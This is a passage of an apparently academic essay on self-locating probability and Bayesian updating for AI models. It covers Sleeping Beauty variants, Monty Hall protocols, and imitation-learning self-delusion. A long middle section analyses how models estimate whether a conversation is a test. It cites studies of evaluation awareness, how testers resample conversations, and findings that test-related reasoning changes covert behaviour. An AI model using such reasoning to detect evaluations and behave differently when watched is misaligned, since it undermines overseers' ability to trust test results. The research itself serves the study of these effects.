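A stronger argument for equal credence is that rejecting it affects ordinary credences. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines the view that we should give less credence to being an observer whose experience is massively deceptive. That view would help answer the worry that we are brains formed by chance in empty space. In the paper's example, someone sits in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, a new person wakes on Tuesday in a white room under green light and is deceived about its colour. If it lands tails, a new person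 wakes in a room that really is green.

Suppose we give the deceived person a tenth of the weight of each of the others. On Monday the coin has not yet been tossed, so heads and tails should be equally likely given that it is Monday. The two heads situations then have weights 1 and 0.1, and the two tails situations have weights 1 and 1. Before we take any evidence into account, the credence in heads is $1.1/3.1$, or about 0.35, although the coin is fair. If we instead fix the credence in heads at 1/2, the credence in heads given Monday becomes about 0.65, which is the same problem Lewis's Beauty has. If all four people get equal weight, both credences are 1/2.

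So how we weight observers within a world can affect what we believe about coins, and is not always the private matter of caring that Adlam describes. Adlam could respond that a coin's chances should set our credences about it, and that purely self-locating information should never change them. Adlam sets aside mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty, but suggests in a footnote that the double halfers are right about Sleeping Beauty. The model with one copy or nine would then give each possibility a credence of 0.5, both before and after it learns that it is copy number 1. The drawback is again that the model doesn't condition on what it learns about its own position.

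### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

Self-location matters even for an agent that always knows who it is and what time it is. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*, Topey discusses a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her instruments on Monday morning that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airstrip. She also learns that she has hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, and that pilots with this condition get such calculations right only half the time. Her calculation happens to be correct, but relying on it seems reckless.

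Let H be that Aisha has enough fuel, E the instrument readings, and D that she is hypoxic on Monday at 10 am. On Sunday evening, at home and thinking clearly, she has a high credence in H given E. Supposing D as well doesn't change that credence, because hypoxia on Monday doesn't impair her reasoning on Sunday. So conditioning on E and D appears to require her to be just as confident of H when she is in the air.

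Topey's solution is that D still means the same thing on Monday, but Aisha's knowledge of the time has changed. D implies that she is impaired now only when she knows that it is Monday at 10 am. An updating rule should therefore match her new credence to her earlier credence on the supposition that she has the evidence and that fourteen hours have passed. On Sunday she can suppose that it is Monday morning and that she is in the middle of a calculation that hypoxia may have spoiled, and her credence in H is lower on that supposition. Topey argues that any reasonable extension of conditioning to beliefs about the time must allow such suppositions, and that it can then accommodate Aisha's caution.

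Caution is the more accurate policy. If Aisha could be sure of carrying out her Sunday reasoning on Monday, sticking to its result would have the highest expected accuracy. But a hypoxic pilot can't be sure of that, and the policy she can follow instead is to calculate and trust whatever result she gets. Suppose she started with credence 0.5 in H and moves to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the result. The result is right half the time, so her expected squared error is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.41$. Staying at 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Topey shows that 0.5 is best under any measure of accuracy by which a person with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than the alternatives.

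Darren Bradley argues for 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty on the ground that merely keeping track of the time can never be a reason to change one's credence in something like the result of a coin toss. Suppose Aisha knows on Sunday everything that will happen to her by Monday, including the instrument readings and the hypoxia. Overnight she learns only that time has passed, yet she should become less confident about the fuel. If that is right, Bradley's principle is false. This doesn't establish 1/3, because there may be other arguments for 1/2.

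Topey's rule applies only to agents that are never unsure who they are or what time it is, so it doesn't apply to a model with several copies. Suppose such a model reads that one of its nine copies is running on a faulty chip and gets half its calculations wrong, while the others make no mistakes. If it gives equal credence to being each copy, its credence that the result of a calculation is correct should be $8/9 + 1/9 \times 1/2$, or about 0.94. But if Adlam is right, nothing requires it to give credence 1/9 to being the faulty copy.

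## A model judging whether it is being tested or used

A model that knows which copy it is may still not know whether its current conversation is a test. In Adlam's terms, this uncertainty is only superficially self-locating, because some process determined whether a tester or an ordinary user started the conversation. Testers and users tend to write different things, so the text is evidence of which one wrote it. To update on that evidence correctly, the model has to consider how the text reached it as well as what it contains.

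### Monty Hall and the protocol

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, revealing a goat. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

It is tempting to rule out door 3 and rescale, which gives the two remaining doors a credence of 1/2 each. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call this naive conditioning, because the only states it considers are the possible locations of the car. The alternative is to condition in a larger space that also includes Monty's protocol, meaning what he would do in each case and with what probability. Suppose he always opens a door that hides a goat and that the contestant didn't pick. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the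 others, and we can call the probability that he opens door 3 $q$. Then

$$c(\text{door 1} \mid \text{Monty opens door 3}) = \frac{\frac13 q}{\frac13 q + \frac13} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If Monty tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, $q$ is 1/2 and the probability that staying wins is 1/3, so switching wins two times in three. That probability is never above 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying.

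The naive answer is correct only if $q = 1$. In that case, Monty opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who saw him open door 2 should be certain of door 3, but naive conditioning would again give 1/2. No protocol makes naive conditioning right for both of the doors he might open. The naive contestant also knows in advance that their credence in door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever Monty does, which violates the martingale property. They lose money if a bookmaker buys a ticket on door 1 from them for 1/3 beforehand and sells it back for 1/2 afterwards.

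Let U be the set of states compatible with what the agent learns. Naive conditioning on U is right exactly when

$$\Pr(\text{agent observes } U \mid w) \ \text{ is the same for every possible state } w \text{ in } U$$

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The agent gets a coarse description of the true state, and that description must be equally likely under every state that fits it. Monty violates this condition because he opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind door 2, but only with probability $q$ if it is behind door 1.

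Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only when the possible observations never overlap, meaning that each state is compatible with just one of them. It can also hold when they overlap, for example if a sensor is chosen at random, independently of the state, and reports accurately. But they show that it often fails. If there are two overlapping observations and both sometimes occur, the condition holds only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In Monty Hall, this means the car would have to be behind door 1 either never or always.

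An agent can't find out from its observations alone whether the condition holds. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that for any frequencies of the different observations, some distribution fits them and satisfies the condition. Grünwald and Halpern reply that this distribution may give probability 0 to states the agent has good reason to consider possible.

### A conversation with an odd feature

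Suppose that 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and that some odd feature appears in 40% of tests and 2% of real uses. If the model notices the feature, its credence that it is in a test should be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.40}{0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.0040}{0.0238} \approx 0.168$$

Now suppose the testers also know about the feature and discard three quarters of the tests that show it, but run enough others to keep tests at 1% of conversations. For every 1,000 tests they write, 400 show the feature and they discard 300 of those. The remaining 700 tests are 1% of 70,000 conversations.

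| Out of 70,000 conversations | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, if testers discard none | 280 | 420 |
| Tests, if they discard three quarters of those with the feature | 100 | 600 |
| Real uses | 1,386 | 67,914 |

The model's credence on seeing the feature should now be 100/1,486, or about 6.7%. A real conversation with the feature always reaches the model, but a test with the feature does so only one time in four. The observation is therefore not equally likely in all the states compatible with it, so coarsening at random fails.

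A model that didn't know about the discarding would also arrive at 16.8%. Its update would be coherent, because its credence would fall to 0.6% if the feature were absent, and the two possible credences, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them, average to the 1% it started with. But someone who knows the protocol can sell it tickets for 0.168 that are worth 0.067 on average, though its loss isn't certain, as the naive contestant's is.

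Discarding also makes the absence of the feature weaker evidence of real use, since the credence in a test then falls only to 0.9%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where one language model plays the user and the computer system for another. If the tested model refuses to cooperate or remarks that this looks like a test, the first model can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. The tested model can't see the abandoned branches from the final one. The absence of anything suspicious so far is therefore weaker evidence of real use than it would be if testers kept every first attempt.

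If the model has no idea how testers select their tests, its credence that it is being tested, once it sees the feature, could be anywhere from 0, if testers discard every test that shows the feature, to about 34%, if they keep only those tests. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes updating rules for agents who don't know the process behind their observations. Grünwald and Halpern add that an agent may realize only after receiving a message which possibilities it should have considered beforehand.

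Grünwald and Halpern use Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem as their example. A lost soldier has credence 1/4 in each of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its two areas. This message doesn't rule out any area. A popular rule is to adopt the new credences that fit the message and differ least from the old ones, as measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, and any odds other than even would also have raised it. Grünwald and Halpern find it more intuitive that it should stay at 0.5, which is what conditioning gives in a suitable larger space. A model that reads "if this is a test, it is probably a safety test" faces the same problem. The popular rule would make it more confident that it is in real use, only because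 someone had described the tests more precisely.

### Where the prior comes from

So far the 1% has been an assumption. A learned agent arguably can't get such a number from the frequencies in its training. Ordinarily, only training episodes change a network's weights, so the frequency of real use among the episodes that shaped it is zero. If the network adopted that frequency as its prior, no amount of conditioning could raise its credence in real use above zero.

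An opponent can reply that an agent can base its prior on evidence from outside its own past. People estimate their life expectancy from records of other people's deaths, and a network's training text includes descriptions of how companies test and sell language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the Olmo models distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally even before developers train them to act as assistants. This fits the reply, but it concerns what tests look like rather than how common they are. Published writing about AI may also give tests far more attention than routine use, and so lead an agent to overestimate how often it is tested.

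A second reply is that developers may train models on records of real conversations, so training can reflect what users ask for and how often. But the developer still chooses the mixture, and training on a recorded conversation is still training. A developer could also tell the model the base rate, which the model could use if it had reason to believe it. If the same statement precedes both tests and real uses, its presence isn't evidence for either.

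These replies show how a learned agent could have a reasonable prior, but they leave the number uncertain.

 

The probability a model should assign to being tested also depends on which conversations it compares its own with. Tests may be 1% of all conversations but a much larger share of those in which someone asks a model to help retrain its successor. Souly and colleagues accept that a model could reasonably suspect a test in such high-stakes situations, because companies probably don't yet use models in them. The model must also assume that its own conversation is equally likely to be any of the comparable ones, and people disagree about this same assumption in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

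### What models write about being tested

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognize that an interaction is part of an evaluation rather than real use (deployment). Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or ask the model whether a conversation is a test, and the two methods can give very different results.

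In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined in two ways whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged that it was being tested. A monitor looked for reasoning about being in an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 also read each conversation and labelled it a test or real use. The researchers also built tests almost entirely from real text by taking real conversations and having the model write a new final answer.

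| Conversations | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Labelled a test when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 5.38% |
| Real conversations with a new final answer | 0.007% | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 26.8% | 99.99% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 1.2% | 100% |
| Programming problems (SWE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Mathematics problems (AIME) | 0% | 99.93% |

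The zeros for programming and mathematics are unsurprising, because the monitor looked only for mentions of alignment tests. But even in the tests for scheming, the model mentioned a test in only about a quarter of cases, though it almost always recognized one when asked.

Other studies give very different rates of spontaneous mention. Souly and colleagues found that, when reasoning before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of their scenarios and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. They counted even hypothetical remarks, and the models often then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' responses in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*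 (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The real-use rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.018% for GPT-5.2, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the model, the kind of conversation and how mentions are counted.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that the models' behavior varied with which test they thought they were in. The models respected the warnings in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that this was the point of the test, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The tests were matched to real cases approximately, but the result suggests that "this is a test" is too coarse a proposition, since a model that is certain of it may still be badly wrong about what its testers are looking for.

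When a model writes that it may be being tested, that reasoning can influence what it does. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they inserted or removed reasoning about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often models acted covertly. The experiment doesn't show how confident a model is when it writes such remarks.

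A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed that it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. Researchers have trained a model to write a certain kind of programming annotation only when it is in a test. If the model writes these annotations but its reasoning never mentions a test, it has recognized the test without saying so.

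Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models and found a direction in each one's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, a random test prompt ranked as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. But this signal hardly predicted which answers mentioned a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was mostly no better than for a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The direction might partly reflect differences in style between the sets of prompts, but strengthening it made models mention tests more often where the researchers tried it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in 15 models that this kind of separation grows with model size.

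Anthropic uses internal evidence too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company reported that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This figure depends on both recognition and its effect on behaviour, so a model that recognized every test but ignored this would score low. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) says the company's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

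### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

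Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 413 tests and 333 real conversations with twelve models, several of them newer. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The models were partly responding to things unrelated to testing, since the identity of the model that wrote the answers in a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings.

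How well models recognize a test also depends on the test. Souly and colleagues took their own staff's programming conversations with Claude, summarized the tasks, and ran them again in a simulated setting. When they showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models were much better at identifying scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage, often because the task was unusually sensitive. If such tasks were equally common in real use, models would suspect a test there too.

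Testers are making their tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that replay real work or give the simulation the instructions and tools models have in deployment. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model that learned about tests from older descriptions may therefore assume an outdated testing protocol.

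### From labels to credences

GPT-5.2 recognized nearly every traditional test, but its label is much weaker evidence than that suggests. If 1% of conversations are traditional tests, and the model labels all of those and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, then the probability that a conversation with this label is a test is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.0538} \approx 0.16$$

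If the tests are instead real conversations with a new final answer, 5.12% of them get the label, and the probability is just under 1%. The two cases have the same label and base rate and differ only in protocol. So a model that notices it is inclined to answer "test" can't turn that inclination into a credence without some idea of what kinds of tests people run.

High scores for telling tests from real use don't show that a model is calibrated either. When a calibrated model gives conversations an 80% chance of being tests, for example, 80% of them are tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models can both be right 90% of the time and differ in whether their confidence matches their correctness. AUROC depends only on the order of the model's probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated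 model.

Calibration, unlike AUROC, also depends on the base rate. In Li and colleagues' collection, 55% of the conversations are tests. If the odd feature from the earlier example appeared there at the same rates, 40% and 2%, a calibrated model that saw it would assign credence 0.96 to being in a test. If only 1% of conversations were tests, the correct credence would be 0.168, so 0.96 would be far too high. A participant in the online discussion *a framework for eval awareness* therefore distinguishes how accurate a model is during tests, how accurate it is in real use, and whether it is well calibrated about both.

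Li and colleagues' "P(eval)" rating is the share of a few yes-or-no questions that a model answers with "test", and it shouldn't be read as a credence. In one of their experiments, six models rated real programming conversations at about 0.5 on average. As credences, these ratings would be badly calibrated, since none of the conversations was a test. The answers can also conflict. On two collections of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked about its origin. This may not be incoherent, because a test can consist of work that someone really needed, but it shows how much the rating depends on the wording of the questions.

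No published study appears to have checked whether a model's credences about being tested obey Bayes' rule, though researchers have run comparable checks on other kinds of questions. Such a check would require four numbers from the model: its credence that it is in a test before some feature appears, the probability of that feature in tests, the probability in real use, and its credence afterwards. A model that gave 1%, 40% and 2% for the first three should give 16.8% for the last. In the conversation that sphelps published, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from a prior of 5 to 10 percent to 0.35, which by Bayes' rule implies that its evidence was roughly 5 to 10 times as likely in a test as in real use. Nobody asked it for those two probabilities, so we can't tell whether their ratio would have matched.

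The check would be difficult to carry out, because people rarely ask a model whether it is in a test except when they are testing it. Even the first such question is therefore evidence of a test, so the answer can't show what the model's credence was before anyone asked. Li and colleagues recognize a related problem, that a question which mentions evaluation may make a model more likely to think it is being evaluated. Asking about somebody else's transcript would avoid giving the model this evidence about its own situation, but the answer would give its credence about that transcript, not about its own conversation.

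## The prize-or-frog problem and taking one's own actions as evidence

The text of a conversation includes the model's own replies. A model that treats these as evidence about the world, just as it treats the user's messages, can talk itself into beliefs that nothing supports. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and trace it to a confusion between an agent's actions and its observations. (Ortega had described the problem with Daniel Braun in 2010, but the 2021 paper applied it to language models.)

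### One prize, one frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. We train a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box someone opens, and $o$ what they find.

The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts a prize with certainty every time.

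Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it follows its own predictions and picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1 and conditions on this as if the expert had done it:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1$$

The model is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. In fact it will find the frog half the time.

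Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the pick as an intervention. This means treating a variable as set from outside, written $do(a)$, so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes. The location of the prize determined the expert's choice, but it had no influence on the model's. After the model has acted and seen the result, the two approaches give these posteriors:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

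$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\propto$ means that we divide the right-hand side by its total for the two boxes, so that the credences sum to 1. The only difference between the formulas is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. Without it, picking a box leaves the credence in each location at 1/2, and the probability of finding the prize is

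$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

The model can still learn from the results of its action. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula gives probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. The first formula gives 0 divided by 0, because a model that has only seen the expert play assigns probability 0 to finding the frog, whichever box it opens.

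### Several rounds

When the agent acts repeatedly, it should choose its next action from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t),\ o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

which treats its past actions as interventions and conditions on its past observations. It can do this in two steps. It draws a possible value of $\theta$ at random according to its current credences, and then acts as the expert would if that value were the true one. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the exploration of new options against the use of the best one so far. Under broad conditions, the agent comes to act like the expert.

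Ortega and colleagues tested this on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts with credence 0.2 that each arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3. Its credence that arm 3 is best then becomes:

| | Arm 3 pays nothing | Arm 3 pays out |
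|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on its own pull | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Treating the pull as an intervention | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Arm 3 is three times as likely to pay nothing if it is not the best arm, so a pull that pays nothing should count against it. But the conditioning agent also takes its own pull as evidence for arm 3, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull that arm if it were the best. Together, the two updates double the odds of arm 3 against each of the other arms. So pulling an arm makes the agent more confident that it is the best, and more likely to pull it again, whether or not it pays.

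The conditioning agent settled on the wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and never tried the best arm. The intervening agent tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

### A fault in the self-model

The model in the prize-or-frog problem makes its mistake before it conditions, so the problem is not a counterexample to conditioning, although it looks like one. The following table gives the probability of each combination when the expert chooses and when the model chooses at random.

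| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opens box 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Expert opens box 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Model opens box 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Model opens box 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that used the last two rows could condition in the ordinary way on having picked box 1, and its credence that the prize is there would be $(1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2$. In general, if the agent knows that its pick is independent of $\theta$, then $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels out of the first formula, leaving the second. As in the Monty Hall puzzle, the agent has to account for the process that produced what it observes, and here that process is its own choice.

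The fault is therefore in the agent's self-model, the part of its predictive distribution that predicts its own actions. The expert's choices were correlated with the prize's location, and the agent assumed that its own choices were too. The deluded agent still has the martingale property, because it expects its credence in box 1 to become 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2, and the average is its present credence of 1/2. But its prior lacks a grain of truth, since it gives no weight to a player who doesn't know where the prize is.

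The two descriptions of the fault suggest different repairs. The agent can be given an accurate model of itself, or it can treat its actions as interventions. An accurate self-model preserves any real evidence in the agent's actions, while intervening discards it. For example, someone who can't recall a door code may learn it by watching their own fingers, and an agent's choice can be evidence about what a copy of it will do. But the self-model has to be updated as training changes how the agent chooses, while intervening doesn't require the agent to predict its own choices.

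Treating the action as an intervention instead requires a causal model. Suppose someone always puts the prize in whichever box the player has just chosen. The records would be the same as before, with a prize in every box opened, but now the choice determines where the prize is. The agent should be certain of finding it, and the rules for interventions give that answer. So the agent can't work out what its action is evidence of from the records alone, and also needs to know whether the prize was in the box before the choice was made.

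### When conditioning does no harm

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the model can't observe that influences both the expert's actions and the results. If the model observes where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds no information and both formulas agree.

The same is approximately true when the observations nearly reveal the hidden cause. Suppose a label names the right box with probability $r$, and the model picks each box with the probability it assigns to the expert picking that box. It finds the prize with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, but if it conditions on its pick, it always assigns probability 1 to finding it. The model finds the prize half the time when the label is uninformative ($r = 0.5$), 82% of the time at $r = 0.9$, and about 98% of the time at $r = 0.99$, where the false certainty does little harm. A language model with a long, detailed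 prompt may often be in this last situation.

### Training the network on its own choices

Nobody can delete the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ from a neural network that has only learned to predict the next item in a sequence. Ortega and colleagues change the training instead:

1. The trainer draws a value of $\theta$ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the network.
2. The network states a probability for each action the expert might take, and then draws its own action from these probabilities.
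3. The expert reveals what it would have done at this point. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The trainer then discards the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the network's action, and the network pays a similar penalty for its prediction of the response.

They call the penalty in step 3 a counterfactual signal, because it concerns an action that nobody carried out, and the penalty in step 4 a factual one. In the prize-or-frog game, the network now opens the wrong box half the time and sees the frog, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. More generally, if the network is flexible enough and training succeeds,

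$$P_{\text{network}}(a_{t+1} \mid a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t) = P_{\text{expert}}(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_t),\ o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The left-hand side is ordinary conditioning. Once the network has learned from its own choices, conditioning on them gives the same result as intervening in a model of the expert.

This method needs an expert who can comment on whatever the network does. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because when the network departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the network's action doesn't help, since the hidden $\theta$ may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem, but they don't solve it.

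*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proposes that the imitator explore to learn how to infer the hidden variable, then apply that inference to the expert's recordings. In theory, this converges to the expert's policy. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), other follow-up methods need either a simulator or an expert who can interact with the imitator.

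*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model further on its own attempts can reduce the delusion without an expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, while the other five varied and only the experts knew them. The network learned that a lock opens once the player has finished flipping switches, and expected this to happen after its own guesses too. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions of success and the true frequencies, measured by relative entropy, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock barely more often than before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), which makes sense because knowing that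 a guess may be wrong doesn't reveal the code.

They also found that a self-model can be wrong about future actions. In one game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players tries to win by playing what winners play. Only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond go on to win, so the share of winners who started with one is

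$$\frac{\frac12 \times \frac14}{\frac12 \times \frac14 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac13$$

The model therefore usually starts with a heart, even though it would play the other two rounds perfectly after a diamond. In effect, it predicts that it will play later rounds as carelessly as the players it learned from. Each time we retrain it on its own winning games, the odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds, provided the initial policy sometimes tries every action.

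### Language models reading their own words

In text written by people, the hidden variable includes whatever the writer knew. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its context, the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author, since people who name an author usually know who it is.

Developers now routinely train chat models on their own outputs, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results. Douglas and colleagues expected such training to reduce these errors but left tests on full-scale language models to future work. Later experiments suggest that the errors persist in some models and that training can reduce them.

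An experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, comes closest to the prize-or-frog problem. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx", and sometimes adding advice supposedly from another model. When there was no advice and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence in that answer was on average within 0.001 of an ideal Bayesian's. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high and it never changed its mind, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

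Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a separate test about which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also stuck to their answers more often when they could see them. But Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability of the model's next answer, so the increase may partly reflect a habit of giving consistent answers rather than a stronger belief about the city.

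Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model's past mistakes can lead to more mistakes. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong totals into the record of the models' earlier answers. They scored later turns only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the record contained no mistakes. A wrong total is some evidence that the model is bad at this task, so it could reasonably lower the model's confidence, but it has no bearing on the next number in the list.

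Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text in a likely way, or that the models reason from scratch each time because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the record. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. They may have ignored their past actions without learning what those actions are evidence of.

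In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on slot-machine problems like Ortega's, using histories in which one of ten arms appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to settle early on the best arm it had tried and leave others untested. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, though still too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained this way lost less reward overall but were more likely than the original model to abandon the best arm permanently. This may not be self-delusion, because an agent can stop exploring too early without taking its own choices as evidence.

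The effect also appears in ordinary conversations. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems in three ways. It solved 90.2% when it saw the whole problem at once, 87.4% when the problem was split into pieces within a single message, and only 65.9% when the pieces came one at a time and it replied after each. Its early replies contained guesses about what was missing, and those guesses were still in the conversation when it gave its final answer. In another test, the researchers added a wrong solution to a complete problem. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when the solution appeared as a hint from the user, and to 33.0% when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. The two insertions also differed in format, which may explain part of the gap.

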